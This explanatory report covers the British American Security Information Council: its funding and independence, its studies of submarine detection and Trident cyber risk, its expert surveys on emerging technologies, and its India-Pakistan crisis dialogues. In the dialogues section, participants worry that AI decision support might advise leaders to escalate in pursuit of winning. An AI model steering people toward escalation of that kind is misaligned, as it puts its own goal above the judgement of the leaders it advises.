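# BASIC, the British American Security Information Council, on AI and nuclear risk

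## What is BASIC, and who pays for its work?

The British American Security Information Council (BASIC) is a small London think tank and registered charity (number 1001081) that works on nuclear weapons policy. It brings officials and experts from rival states into private meetings, and it publishes reports on what they tell each other and what governments might do about it. In recent years it has also worked on artificial intelligence (AI), mostly on how new military technology might make a nuclear crisis harder to control.

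BASIC's stated mission is to protect humanity and the Earth's ecosystem from nuclear risks and related security threats. In its profile on nonproliferation.eu, *BASIC*, the think tank describes a team of 20, with headquarters in London and a presence in Berlin and Rome. The *British American Security Information Council* page of the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, lists 13 employees for 2024, along with 13 trustees and 350 volunteers. The two staff counts need not conflict, because the profile is more recent and its staff list includes interns and non-resident fellows. The 350 volunteers are probably the members of BASIC's network for people early in their careers, which had about that many active members in 2024.

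BASIC was probably founded in 1987. Its trustees give that year in their annual reports and accounts, which the Open Charities website reproduces under the title *British American Security Information Council*, and they expect to mark the fortieth anniversary in 2027. Wikipedia's article gives 1986. BASIC became a registered charity in December 1990.

The "American" in BASIC's name once referred to a US office. In 2006 the Ford Foundation gave BASIC $175,000, partly to build up its US branch, and the Hewlett Foundation still has a Washington address for it. BASIC's current profile doesn't mention a US office.

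### Leadership and programmes

Sebastian Brixey-Williams has run BASIC alone since late 2022, after serving as co-director with Marion Messmer. According to BASIC's profile on nonproliferation.eu, he was one of three British delegates to an expert track of the P5 process from 2023 to 2024. The P5 process brings together the five nuclear-armed states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement that limits the spread of nuclear weapons and commits its parties to pursue disarmament. Gry Thomasen, a specialist in European security, became research director in 2024. Helena Harding, whose background is in organisational development, has chaired the trustees since December 2024.

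BASIC has four programmes. The Emerging Voices Network trains people at the start of their careers and publishes their work. Non-Proliferation and Disarmament follows how states carry out the NPT. Risk Reduction deals mainly with Europe and Russia. Responsibilities and Global Governance, which was called Nuclear Responsibilities until early 2026, runs BASIC's dialogues between India and Pakistan and its project on military AI. Until early 2024, BASIC also had a separate technology programme, which it then merged into Risk Reduction.

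### How BASIC worked before AI

The Trident Commission is an example of the older method. Trident is Britain's submarine-launched nuclear missile system, and in 2011 BASIC set up a cross-party commission on whether to replace it. Three senior politicians chaired it: Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, Malcolm Rifkind, a former Conservative defence and foreign secretary, and Menzies Campbell, a former leader of the Liberal Democrats. In their final report, in July 2014, the commissioners supported keeping Britain's nuclear weapons, even though BASIC is a charity with disarmament among its aims. BASIC's contribution was to get people who began with opposing views to work through the question together.

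From 2000 to 2024, BASIC ran the secretariat of a group of British parliamentarians interested in global security. It also advised the Stockholm Initiative, a group of 16 states looking for disarmament steps that members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could agree on.

Much of the rest was unofficial diplomacy. Track 1 means formal talks between governments. Track 2 dialogue involves only non-officials, such as academics and retired officers. In Track 1.5 dialogue, serving officials join them, but in a personal capacity, so nothing they say commits their government. BASIC had been running talks on NATO and Russia, and after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 it lost all contact with Russian officials but kept its contacts with Russian experts outside government. Participants in unofficial talks speak freely on the understanding that nobody will quote them by name, so outsiders usually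 have to trust the organiser's summary.

### Where AI could enter nuclear command

BASIC's work on AI often refers to emerging and disruptive technologies, or EDTs, which are new technologies that may upset existing military balances. The usual examples are AI, cyber tools, drones and hypersonic missiles. In its work on South Asia, BASIC narrowed the term to technologies already in development or likely to develop over the next five to ten years.

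Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, means the people, procedures, sensors and networks through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and passes on the order. States could use AI at three points in this system.

- **Early warning.** Satellites and radars produce a stream of signals, and someone has to decide whether a given signal is a missile. Software that learns from past data could do this faster. It could also fail on something it has never met, and real attacks are, fortunately, missing from the data. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and it was the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, who judged the alarm to be false.
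- **Advice to decision-makers.** An AI system could combine intelligence reports, estimate what an adversary intends and set out options. A leader would still decide, but on a picture that a machine had assembled, and with perhaps only minutes to question it.
- **Transmission of orders.** AI could route messages around damaged networks or spot intruders in them. At the far end of this range lies a system that could send a launch order with no person involved.

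These uses carry very different risks, so a warning about "AI in nuclear command" means little unless it is about a specific use. AI can also affect a nuclear crisis from outside the command chain, for instance through faked videos that inflame the public or through its use in conventional weapons.

### Income and donors

BASIC's income more than tripled between 2020 and 2024. The table combines the income totals with the donor lists in the accounts. The government shares are sums of the named grants.

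| Year | Income | Spending | UK government | Next largest government | All governments, share of income | Largest other donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £290,629 | £294,277 | £82,197 | Sweden, £75,978 | 58% | Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust, £35,995 |
| 2021 | £647,161 | £438,012 | £176,302 | Netherlands, £128,318 | 74% | CRDF Global, £73,323 |
| 2022 | £661,291 | £758,203 | £272,968 | Netherlands, £75,995 | 68% | Ploughshares Fund, £61,373 |
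| 2023 | £775,132 | £725,958 | £338,589 | Canada, £86,338 | 68% | Polden-Puckham Charitable Foundation, £150,000 |
| 2024 | £984,390 | £930,937 | £394,014 | Canada, £88,929 | 63% | Polden-Puckham Charitable Foundation, £149,920 |

The deficit in 2022 looks worse than it was, because several grants for that year's work had arrived at the end of 2021.

Britain has been the largest single donor every year, and in 2024 it supplied 40% of all income. Some published totals for BASIC's government funding are lower than the ones above. The Charity Commission's *Financial history* of BASIC puts government grants for 2024 at about £474,000. A note in BASIC's accounts counts only UK Foreign Office money as government grants, which gives £394,014. But the donor list for the same year also includes Canada, Norway, the United States and the Netherlands, which together with Britain gave £617,271.

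Private foundations pay for most of the rest. Polden-Puckham, a British trust, committed £450,000 over three years to a project on European security. American foundations used to be more prominent among the donors. Ford and Hewlett both gave money, and the Carnegie Corporation gave $46,900 in 2015 and $160,000 in 2019. By 2024 the Ploughshares Fund was the only American foundation among donors of more than £10,000.

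### Grants for work on technology

The one grant explicitly for military AI is small. The Government of Canada's entry for *Exploring Best Practices for the Responsible Military Use of AI* lists C$49,563 (roughly £26,000) from the Department of National Defence, for September 2025 to October 2026. The money comes from a scheme that pays outside researchers to inform Canadian defence policy. The same scheme paid for a BASIC study of emerging technologies and arms control, published in 2024.

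The British grants are much larger. The Counter Proliferation and Arms Control Centre, a UK government unit, funded BASIC's 2024–25 project on new technologies and crises between India and Pakistan, *Addressing Emerging Nuclear Risks to Crisis Prevention and Management in South Asia*. BASIC's accounts give no separate sum for the project, but the unit's two previous South Asia grants were worth £299,999 and £285,298. In 2024 the Nuclear Responsibilities programme received £326,935, of which £44,753 was American money for its NPT work. That leaves about £282,000 from Britain for South Asia. This figure covers the end of one grant and the start of the next, so it is only a rough indication of the technology project's funding.

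Smaller sums came from other funders. On its *Technological Risk* page, BASIC thanks British Pugwash (a scientists' group concerned with weapons of mass destruction), the Network for Social Change and Polden-Puckham for supporting its earlier technology work, but doesn't give amounts. The Harvard Sussex Program contributed £18,950 in 2023, when BASIC was helping with a study of AI and chemical and biological weapons. CRDF Global, an American non-profit, passed on money from a US government threat-reduction office for research on submarine detection in the South China Sea. The table counts CRDF Global as a private donor, so the government share it gives for 2021 may be too low.

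### Does government money limit what BASIC can say?

The five governments that funded BASIC in 2024 all belong to NATO and rely on nuclear deterrence, the threat of nuclear retaliation to prevent an attack. Britain and the United States have their own nuclear weapons, while Canada, Norway and the Netherlands depend on their allies'. BASIC gets most of its income from such governments, so it is reasonable to wonder whether it can freely tell them that deterrence is a mistake or that some military uses of AI should be ruled out.

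The public record of BASIC's finances contains no case of a government pressing it to change a finding, but accounts and grant registers are unlikely to record such pressure. They do show that money affects which subjects BASIC studies. This can happen without any pressure, because a charity that depends on project grants does the projects that funders will pay for. BASIC's disarmament programme went quiet in 2023 after a Swedish grant ended and its manager left, and it recovered once new grants arrived. A programme on nuclear weapons law, which was examining whether parts of British nuclear doctrine are lawful, had less than £6,000 to spend in 2022. The trustees called it "somewhat dormant", and by 2023 it was no longer on their list of programmes.

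There is also a rough pattern in who pays for what. Britain has mainly funded dialogue and risk reduction, along with some work on peaceful uses of nuclear technology. The Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust, a Quaker foundation, provided the money when BASIC began studying the harm done by Britain's own nuclear weapons programme, and Ploughshares paid for a project on a world beyond deterrence. Norway is an exception, because it is a NATO member but paid for BASIC's young network to write about the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, a subject that nuclear-armed states have often treated as an attack on their policies.

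BASIC responds to this worry by saying that it takes no core funding from any state and is open about who pays for its projects. Its accounts mostly support this. From 2020 to 2024, every government grant on the donor lists was restricted, so BASIC could spend it only on an agreed purpose. The money it could spend freely came from trusts and small donors, and the trustees say they value it because it gives them "greater political independence". In 2024 this came to only £132,944, or about 14% of income.

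Project money and core money are less separate than claimed, because project grants also cover a share of BASIC's management and support costs. In 2024 BASIC moved £87,484 from restricted to general funds, explaining in one line that this corrected the "risk classification" of a project. The trustees put their reserves at about six months of operating costs, but the unrestricted part would cover four months of total spending at the 2024 rate. BASIC could survive the loss of a small grant without much trouble, but the loss of Britain's grant would be much harder to survive.

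BASIC's other safeguards are more ordinary. The Charity Commission's *Governance* page records that it has a policy on conflicting interests, and BASIC prints disclaimers in its reports. Messmer (2020), in *Strategic Risk Reduction in the European Context*, thanked the Dutch foreign ministry for funding the work and noted that the report did not directly reflect the Dutch government's views. According to the same report, the opinions were the author's and not necessarily BASIC's. Readers can learn from such disclaimers who is responsible for a report's views, but not what its author decided to leave out.

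Britain provides a large part of BASIC's funding, but this has evidently not stopped BASIC's director from speaking openly. He says publicly that he works towards a security system that does not depend on nuclear deterrence. He also worked on the legality of using nuclear weapons during a fellowship at Harvard in 2024–25, after BASIC's own programme on the law had lapsed.

In the work on AI, a funder's influence is therefore most likely to show in how the grant frames the question. The Canadian defence department asked for "actionable best practices for Canada and its allies" in the responsible use of AI. A researcher can respond by recommending severe restrictions, or even argue that some uses should be off limits, but the starting point is that militaries will use AI and want to know how to do it well.

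## How did BASIC come to study new technologies and nuclear weapons?

BASIC's work on new technology began in 2015 with British submarines. Parliament was about to vote on replacing the four boats that carry Trident missiles, and the replacements would probably be on patrol into the 2060s. BASIC and British Pugwash wanted to know whether an enemy might be able to find the new submarines by then. AI was a minor part of this question at first. By 2024, a BASIC researcher treated AI as the main way technology would change the politics of nuclear weapons.

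### Why it matters whether a submarine can hide

Britain always has at least one of these submarines at sea, and its deterrent depends on nobody else knowing where that submarine is. If a warning system reports incoming missiles, a government that keeps its weapons in places the enemy knows about may lose them by waiting to find out whether the warning is true. A government with weapons on a hidden submarine can wait, because the submarine will survive an attack and can retaliate afterwards. But if leaders suspect that an enemy is following the submarine, they lose this reason to wait, and in a crisis they would be under pressure to fire before the enemy sinks it.

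The first publications gave strong warnings. In *Will Trident Still Work in the Future?*, Paul Ingram (2016), then BASIC's director, called it "undeniable" that new technology could end the stealth of even the quietest submarines. In *The Inescapable Net*, a briefing for parliamentarians, David Hambling (2016) compared the traditional submarine hunt to a few police officers looking for a fugitive in a wilderness. He argued that cheap drones would add thousands of searchers, enough to sweep the whole area, and that submarines would have "no hiding place".

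Hambling's own numbers make this look doubtful for the open ocean. He quoted an estimate that thirty to forty drones with magnetic sensors could patrol 2,500 square kilometres. Tom Stefanick writes in *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025) that American missile submarines can use tens of millions of square kilometres. At the rate Hambling quoted, watching even ten million would take at least 120,000 drones in the air at once, and the model he described could fly for only ninety minutes. Hambling expected endurance to improve, however, and also wrote about underwater gliders that can listen for months at a time.

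The scientists the project consulted were more careful. British Pugwash brought together seventeen scientists, technical experts and academics in May 2016, and BASIC, Pugwash and the University of Leicester held a larger conference that September. *Impact of emerging technologies on the future of SSBNs* (Naughton and Brixey-Williams, 2016) reported on both meetings (SSBNs are nuclear-powered submarines that carry ballistic missiles). Participants in the May workshop concluded that the sea was becoming more transparent, and that engineers in the field aimed to sense the entire ocean within five to ten years. They did not try to predict when submarines would lose their advantage, or whether countermeasures would work.

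At the conference, Brixey-Williams suggested that a navy could avoid searching the whole ocean by waiting at a narrow passage that submarines have to use, detecting one there and then following it. He thought reliable trailing might be technically possible within a decade or so, though that didn't mean any government would pay for it. The conference report also noted that a navy can make only a handful of major changes to a submarine over its life, while the technology for finding it may go through dozens of generations in the same period.

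### What AI adds to the search

A submarine makes some noise, leaves a wake, and disturbs the Earth's magnetic field with its steel hull. These small signals can reveal it, but they are hard to tell apart from everything else in the sea.

David Caplin, a physicist at Imperial College London, explained the magnetic detection of submarines at the conference. A submarine's magnetic signal weakens with the cube of the distance, so at ten times the distance it is a thousand times fainter. (A technical note by Ingram in Hambling's briefing used the square of the distance, which makes detection look easier than it is.) The most sensitive detectors might still register a submarine from about 30 kilometres away, but picking its signal out of the background would take a lot of computing power.

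Software that learns from data could do some of this sorting. It could learn what a stretch of ocean normally looks and sounds like and flag anything unusual. It could also combine different kinds of evidence, so that a faint sound and a slight magnetic disturbance in the same place count for more together than either does alone. In the Cold War, American staff analysed the output of the US Navy's underwater listening network by reading paper traces. By 2016, according to one discussion at the conference, a smartphone could do the analysis.

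Sceptics at the conference doubted that any of this would matter much in a real crisis. Paul Schulte, an honorary professor at the University of Birmingham, asked whether an enemy could control underwater drones reliably, given how hard it is to communicate through water. He also asked whether an enemy could count on stopping every British, American and French submarine at once. If it missed one, it would bring on the retaliation it was trying to prevent. Tom McKane, a former senior official at the Ministry of Defence, saw the new sensors as another stage in an old competition between submarines and their hunters. Most participants agreed there was no immediate threat to the British fleet.

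Naughton and Brixey-Williams partly answered this by arguing that even a false belief that a rival can find one's submarines may be enough to cause a dangerous reaction. This seems right, but it also counts against the project's early publications. If belief alone can do harm, so can telling people, on weak evidence, that submarines will have nowhere to hide.

### How the forecasts have held up

Parliament approved the new submarines in July 2016. BASIC kept working on submarine detection, and Brixey-Williams returned to it in a 2020 article for The Strategist, *Prospects for game-changers in submarine-detection technology*. By then he had better evidence, because Sea Hunter, an American prototype of an uncrewed ship, had reportedly tracked a diesel-electric submarine from 3.2 kilometres away with little human supervision. Such ships cost about $20 million each, compared with $1 billion for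 a new frigate. But he was more cautious than BASIC had been in 2016, and declined to give a firm date for a breakthrough. He recalled that analysts in the 1970s and 1980s had also expected the oceans to become transparent, and that the US Navy had responded with effective countermeasures.

The ten years that people spoke of in 2016 have now passed. In 2025, Stefanick still described American missile submarines as extremely difficult to detect, and expected missile submarines to remain reliable for another twenty years and beyond. He gave two reasons. First, any algorithm can extract only so much from noisy data, especially when the other side adds jamming and decoys. Second, the same sensors and drones can protect submarines, and a navy can install and maintain them much more easily near its own coast than near an enemy's. China and Russia keep their missile submarines close to home partly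 for this reason.

A September 2025 article from City St George's, University of London, gives the opposite view. It describes AI as a "game changer" because it can merge data from hundreds of cooperating vessels and never gets tired. Better AI can get more out of the available measurements, but it can't recover a signal that no sensor picked up. A lot therefore depends on how many sensors a navy can place in the right waters, and whether an opponent lets them stay there. For Britain and the United States, Stefanick has the stronger argument at present, although a navy that had made a breakthrough would be unlikely to announce it.

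Smaller nuclear forces may be less safe. Brixey-Williams warned in 2020 that by the early 2030s, relatively noisy submarines, such as India's first class of missile submarines, could be less likely to survive. Stefanick's analysis covers only China, Russia and the United States, so it doesn't establish whether this is true for India.

### "Hacking UK Trident"

BASIC's next report examined cyber-attack as another threat to confidence in the same submarines. In *Hacking UK Trident*, Abaimov and Ingram (2017) used public sources and invented scenarios to assess the risk. The worst outcomes they considered were loss of life and even an exchange of nuclear weapons. They also argued that the fear of an attack could undermine stability even if none had happened, because a government that thinks someone may have tampered with its submarines can no longer be sure it could retaliate.

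The Ministry of Defence gave assurances that nobody could breach a submarine's operating systems at sea, because they have no internet connection there. BASIC recorded its doubts in *Report highlights Trident nuclear hack vulnerabilities*. Abaimov and Ingram accepted that a submarine on patrol is cut off from other networks, apart from receiving very simple messages. But IBTimes UK, in *Can Britain's Trident nuclear subs be hacked?*, quoted them as calling it "patently false and complacent" to conclude that Trident is therefore safe. They argued that isolation at sea does not protect a submarine while people build, refit and update it.

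The report drew much press attention. Des Browne, the former defence secretary who had co-chaired BASIC's Trident Commission, told the Guardian that it would be "irresponsibly complacent" to imagine such systems were immune, according to BASIC's *UK's Trident nuclear submarines 'vulnerable to catastrophic hack'* (2017). The report did not claim that anyone had broken into Trident. According to the report, only a highly sophisticated group, probably backed by a major state, would have any hope of success. The report makes a reasonable case that isolation is not a complete defence, but public sources can't establish how large the remaining risk is.

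### Which technologies worry experts most?

Until then, BASIC had studied one threat at a time. Marina Favaro, who ran its Emerging Technologies programme in 2020 and 2021, worked on comparing them. King's College London, not BASIC, published her main study, *Weapons of Mass Distortion* (Favaro, 2021). In it, she asked which technologies were most likely, over the next ten years, to push a crisis between Britain and another nuclear-armed state towards nuclear use, not what might start the crisis.

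Favaro cut a long list to ten technologies, using published research, interviews, a trial study and a workshop to test her assumptions. She then ran a STREAM survey, in which experts score technologies against set criteria. Sixty-one people took part, 58% of them from policy and the rest from science and technology. They answered fourteen questions about each technology, such as whether it would help a state to disarm its enemy in a first strike, and what legal or technical barriers Britain would face in adopting it. A machine-learning program then grouped technologies with similar scores.

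| Group | Effect in a crisis | Impact | Feasibility for Britain | Technologies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distort | Corrupts the information leaders rely on | Higher | Higher | Deepfakes; satellite jamming and spoofing |
| Compress | Leaves less time to decide | Higher | Lower | Hypersonic missiles; robot swarms; anti-satellite weapons; AI-powered cyber operations; close manoeuvres between satellites |
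| Thwart | Blunts a nuclear attack | Lower | Lower | Directed-energy weapons, such as lasers |
| Illuminate | Gives leaders better information | Lower | Higher | AI for intelligence and surveillance; small surveillance satellites |

The first group ranked as the most worrying. Favaro warned that if forged material gets into classified intelligence, leaders may stop trusting their own sources and strike blindly, possibly first. She proposed laws against harmful deepfakes, starting with non-consensual pornography, and international protection for the satellites that warn of missile attack.

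AI appears in three of the four groups, so the survey has no single verdict on it. The experts thought AI for surveillance would mostly help, by giving leaders a clearer picture, but in the submarine project better surveillance was the danger. Both can be true, because seeing that an enemy's missiles are still in their silos may calm a crisis, while finding the submarine that an enemy relies on for retaliation could make it much worse.

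Favaro acknowledged that the survey treated each technology separately, although states will use them in combination, and that it left out how an adversary might respond. She also warned that experts can fall for hype. The survey's groups are rather thin, since one contains a single technology. The AI scores are also outdated, because they depended on guesses made in 2020 and 2021 about what AI could do by 2030. BASIC later used the same kind of survey in its work on India and Pakistan.

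### New technology and arms control treaties

The last large study from BASIC's technology programme, Chris Spedding's *Mapping the Influence of Disruptive Technologies on Future Arms Control Agreements*, came out in March 2024. Spedding concluded that technology will greatly change the world around nuclear weapons but will leave the weapons themselves much the same. An engineer by training, he reviewed 22 technological trends and then checked the results in interviews with experts from outside nuclear policy. He rated each trend, from "somewhat influential" to "step-change", on how much it could at its peak affect the design of nuclear weapons, the verification of treaties, or the conditions in which states negotiate them.

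None of the seven trends that affect weapon design got the top rating. Underwater drones were rated "influential" because diesel-electric drones can't match the performance of a nuclear submarine. This assessment was very different from what BASIC had published in 2016. Three of the eleven trends that affect negotiations got the top rating, and two of those three were forms of AI: autonomous cyber operations and AI-generated media. Spedding argued that human hackers need a long time to prepare a major attack and can't easily repeat it, whereas AI agents might attack continuously. AI that advises military decision-makers, the use closest to nuclear command, was rated only "influential".

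These ratings are one researcher's judgement and are not always consistent. Spedding listed metamaterials, which are engineered to bend light or sound in unusual ways, as "very influential", but then explained why he had rated them "step-change". He also rated "digital twins" (detailed computer models of a physical system) as "very influential" on weapon design, because a state might use them to develop new weapons quickly and in secret. This is a sizeable exception to his main conclusion, although he thought the barriers were still high.

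Cyber operations have developed in the direction Spedding expected. He named two signs of rapid progress to watch for: an American government competition for AI systems that find and fix software flaws, and the sale of AI security agents. The competition held its final in August 2025, and companies now sell such agents. Only three years before his report, Favaro's experts had put AI-powered cyber operations in a lower-feasibility group.

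If Spedding is right about the weapons, negotiators can limit missiles and warheads much as before. Getting states to agree will be harder. He expected future treaties to involve more than two countries and to trade limits on one kind of weapon for limits on another. He also feared that a disinformation campaign could turn the public against arms control during a crisis. So he recommended better ways to identify AI-generated content, public expert groups to track new technology, and clearer statements by Britain, France and the United States about when they would use nuclear weapons.

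He did not propose a treaty on the technologies themselves. Participants in the 2016 conference had already thought limits on submarine-detection technology were unrealistic, because it has many civilian uses and inspectors would struggle to detect violations. The same difficulty applies to AI, perhaps more so, since software is easy to copy and hide.

Spedding wrote that work on arms control today is valuable because nobody can predict the politics of 2034 or 2044. But that unpredictability means today's work might just as easily turn out to be useless. A better reason is that agreements take years to negotiate, and very little is now left to build on. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces expired in February 2026, and BASIC pointed out at the time that the two countries were not negotiating a new one.

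## What has BASIC found about AI and nuclear crises between India and Pakistan?

India and Pakistan have no arms control treaties like those between Washington and Moscow. They have some smaller agreements, including a 1988 promise not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have ended every crisis so far without using nuclear weapons. Since 2024 BASIC has studied whether AI and other new technologies could change this. Its researchers found a lot of worry about AI, especially about disinformation, and wide agreement that humans should keep control of nuclear decisions. They did not measure what AI does in a crisis, and AI played almost no part in their simulations.

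### Starting with responsibilities

BASIC uses its Nuclear Responsibilities Approach in dialogues between India and Pakistan. Each side discusses what responsibilities it has around nuclear weapons, and to whom, before anyone makes accusations. BASIC developed the approach with a University of Birmingham institute that Nicholas Wheeler, a professor of international relations, directed until 2019. Wheeler, who is also a fellow at BASIC, co-wrote a practical guide to the method in 2021.

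Repussard, Wheeler and Cervasio (2025), in *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies in South Asia*, trace much of the suspicion between rivals to two habits. First, governments see their own weapons as defensive and assume that the other side knows this. In 1983, for example, the American defence secretary Caspar Weinberger said the Soviet Union need not worry about a planned American missile shield, because the Soviets knew that the United States would never strike first. Second, governments treat whatever a rival does as hostile, so that even a concession looks like a trick.

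Accusations tend to strengthen both habits. People who first have to explain what their own country owes to others may notice how its actions look from across the border. Wheeler and his co-authors call this "security dilemma sensibility", the ability to see that an adversary may be acting out of fear and that one's own side may have caused that fear.

The India-Pakistan project on new technology began with a survey of experts. Participants then met in Manama, Bahrain, in November 2024 to map the risks that each side saw and identify which ones they shared. They met again in Istanbul in February 2025 to propose "responsible practices" and debate whether each was desirable and feasible. Two Indian and two Pakistani participants then wrote up the proposals together.

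Participants in Istanbul disagreed about what drives the rivalry between India and Pakistan. Some thought it was misperception, but others thought the two countries have interests that really conflict, in which case distrust is sensible and talking won't remove it. Even understanding the other side's fears may not be enough. India says it needs new technology because of China, so it can't easily give up weapons to reassure Pakistan.

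### What 44 experts thought

The survey used STREAM, the same scoring method as Favaro's earlier study. BASIC invited 109 experts in July and August 2024, and 44 answered: 20 Pakistanis, 13 Indians and 11 people from outside South Asia (Repussard 2024, *Perceptions of Emerging & Disruptive Technologies on Crisis Prevention & Management*). They came from universities, think tanks, non-governmental organisations and elsewhere.

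The experts could answer ten questions about each of eleven technologies. Six were about effects, such as whether the technology might provoke an attack, cause misunderstandings, weaken nuclear command or leave leaders less time to decide. The other four were about how far India and Pakistan had developed the technology and what obstacles they faced. The experts rated effects from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive), with 4 as neutral.

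| Technology | Preventing crises: Indians | Pakistanis | Others | Managing crises: Indians | Pakistanis | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI for command, intelligence and surveillance | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| AI for information warfare | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| AI for weapons | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| AI for cyber operations | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
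| Quantum technology for command, intelligence and surveillance | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Missiles with several independently aimed warheads | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Hypersonic cruise missiles | 3.6 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Missile defence | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Directed-energy weapons | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Anti-satellite jamming and spoofing | 3.5 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
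| Anti-satellite weapons that destroy their target | 3.4 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 2.9 |

Indian and outside experts gave AI for information warfare, which includes deepfakes and automated propaganda, their lowest score on crisis prevention. Pakistani experts gave hypersonic missiles an even lower score. AI for command, intelligence and surveillance scored close to neutral. Repussard writes that the experts thought AI for information warfare would do more harm during a crisis than before one, but the scores of all three groups indicate that it would do more harm before one.

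Repussard found the Pakistani experts more negative overall and suspected that experts were biased towards technologies their own country leads in. This fits the scores for hypersonic missiles, missile defence and anti-satellite weapons, where India is ahead and the two groups differed by up to 1.3 points. It hardly fits the scores for AI, where the groups differed by at most 0.2 points on three of the four uses, the exception being AI for weapons.

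This agreement may be the survey's most useful result, because rivals who see the same danger have something to negotiate about. But each group also thought the other country was ahead in AI for information warfare, so their agreement may partly reflect that each sees the other country as the threat.

Repussard also noticed that the experts gave worse scores to more developed technologies, and called this the "Maturity-Perception Effect". The evidence for this is weak. It comes from eleven technologies, one of which (missiles with several warheads) doesn't fit the pattern. Comparing different technologies at one moment also can't show that experts' opinion of a technology gets worse as it develops.

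Repussard acknowledges that many respondents were already known to BASIC or its contacts. With groups this small, gaps of 0.1 or 0.2 are probably noise. The survey asked about nuclear command, but the published scores combine that answer with others, so there is no separate estimate of AI's effect on it. The experts were judging the AI of mid-2024, and AI has advanced so much since then, especially in programming, that the scores for cyber operations may be out of date.

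### What the dialogues concluded about AI

Participants in Manama chose five of the eleven technologies for closer discussion, including two uses of AI, information warfare and cyber operations. They did not choose AI for command, intelligence and surveillance, the category closest to early warning, although it matters a great deal for neighbours who could hit each other with missiles within minutes. Participants came closest to the subject in Istanbul, where they warned that an algorithm might exaggerate or misread a threat and leave no time for a person to step in. Repussard and colleagues do not estimate how often this might happen.

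Participants said that deepfakes on social media could start a crisis or make one harder to end. They feared that militant groups or other outsiders might use deepfakes to draw India and Pakistan into a war that neither wanted, though AI could also help to detect the fakes quickly. In cyber operations, they thought AI would speed up attacks and leave leaders less time to decide, but could also detect intruders with fewer false alarms.

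Participants in Istanbul thought AI decision support could help leaders make sense of a crisis moving quickly on several fronts. They also worried that it might advise leaders to escalate, either because it predicted that the adversary would or because it was trying to win. Repussard and colleagues write that "a number of simulations" have shown this risk, but they cite two magazine articles as evidence. BASIC didn't test any AI systems itself.

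The strongest agreement was that no country should ever take humans out of nuclear command. The main proposals for the two governments and their experts were:

- **Declarations.** India and Pakistan would each promise to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, as Joe Biden and Xi Jinping did in November 2024.
- **A ban on some cyber attacks.** The two countries would extend their 1988 agreement to cover nuclear command systems and the satellites that support them.
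- **Hotlines.** Officers could use the existing military hotline, or a new one, to ask about alarming uses of AI or suspected cyber attacks.
- **A joint working group.** Technical experts and policymakers would meet regularly, much as an American-Soviet commission once did to deal with disputes over arms agreements.

Participants raised good objections to their own ideas. Some thought that India and Pakistan would not make the declarations unless the five nuclear-armed states recognised by the NPT did so first. A cyber ban would be hard to verify, and leaders who distrust each other might not rely on it when they most needed to. Participants recognised that a promise of human control would not remove the risks of decision support, since a leader can make the final decision but still depend on a machine's advice.

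### A simulated crisis, move by move

In February 2026 BASIC ran two crisis simulations in Bahrain with Indian and Pakistani participants. *Addressing Future Nuclear Crisis Scenarios in South Asia through a Responsibility-Based Approach* (Wheeler, Sooi and colleagues, 2026) describes them in detail. Two fictional countries, Yellow and Purple, stood in for India and Pakistan. Each team had eight roles, including a head of government, ministers, diplomats and a military operations chief with a hotline to the other side. Teams could take up to six actions in each of four rounds and didn't know that the fourth would be the last. BASIC staff judged the results and did not let any other country intervene.

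The second simulation came closer to nuclear use. In this one the teams swapped sides, so Pakistanis played Yellow and Indians played Purple.

The scenario starts on 27 August 2028, when an explosion in Yellow's capital caused many civilian casualties. Nobody claimed responsibility. Yellow's intelligence service thought Purple might have sponsored the attack but was unsure, while Purple's reported that no state-backed group in Purple had carried it out. Two weeks later Yellow bombed a suspected terrorist training compound in Purple. BASIC had written this strike into the scenario before play began, so Yellow's players did not choose it.

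In the first round, Purple hit a Yellow army base with missiles and drones, and said over the hotline that it did not want to escalate further. Yellow replied with cyber attacks, drones and missiles that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. The missiles struck an air base that housed Purple's nuclear-capable aircraft. Yellow's players had picked the target in a hurry and had not consciously decided to threaten Purple's nuclear forces, but Purple's defence minister saw "a counterforce strike by Yellow to degrade our nuclear capabilities".

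In round 2, Purple proposed a ceasefire and a joint investigation into the original explosion. It also struck several bases, one of which held both conventional and nuclear forces, and launched a cyber attack on Yellow's power grid. Yellow attacked five military sites and Purple's grid. Purple moved short-range nuclear weapons forward in either this round or the next (the report's list of moves and its narrative give different rounds).

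In round 3, Yellow accepted the investigation, and the two sides began to discuss a ceasefire. They also bombed each other's oil refineries. Purple used a non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse, which disables electronics, against a Yellow city. It then leaked a false story to the BBC and Reuters that nuclear missile submarines from Red, the stand-in for China, had arrived at a Purple port. Yellow massed troops near the border and began civil defence exercises for a nuclear attack.

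In Round 4, the submarine story alarmed Yellow more than anything else, and its operations chief spoke of an "imminent risk" of nuclear attack. But by now both teams thought they had done enough to claim victory at home, and some players feared events were slipping out of control. Purple offered a ceasefire and Yellow accepted, although one of Yellow's ministers wanted "one more hit" first and its defence minister later said the team had suspected a bluff.

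Technology mostly made the crisis worse. Missiles and bases with both conventional and nuclear roles made it hard to tell the purpose of an attack, and cyber attacks spread the fighting to civilian infrastructure. The teams spoke over the hotline in every round, yet the crisis escalated faster than in the first simulation, in which Purple eventually stopped answering Yellow's calls. They also used the hotline to agree the ceasefire. None of the recorded moves depended on AI, and the submarine story spread through an ordinary leak to journalists.

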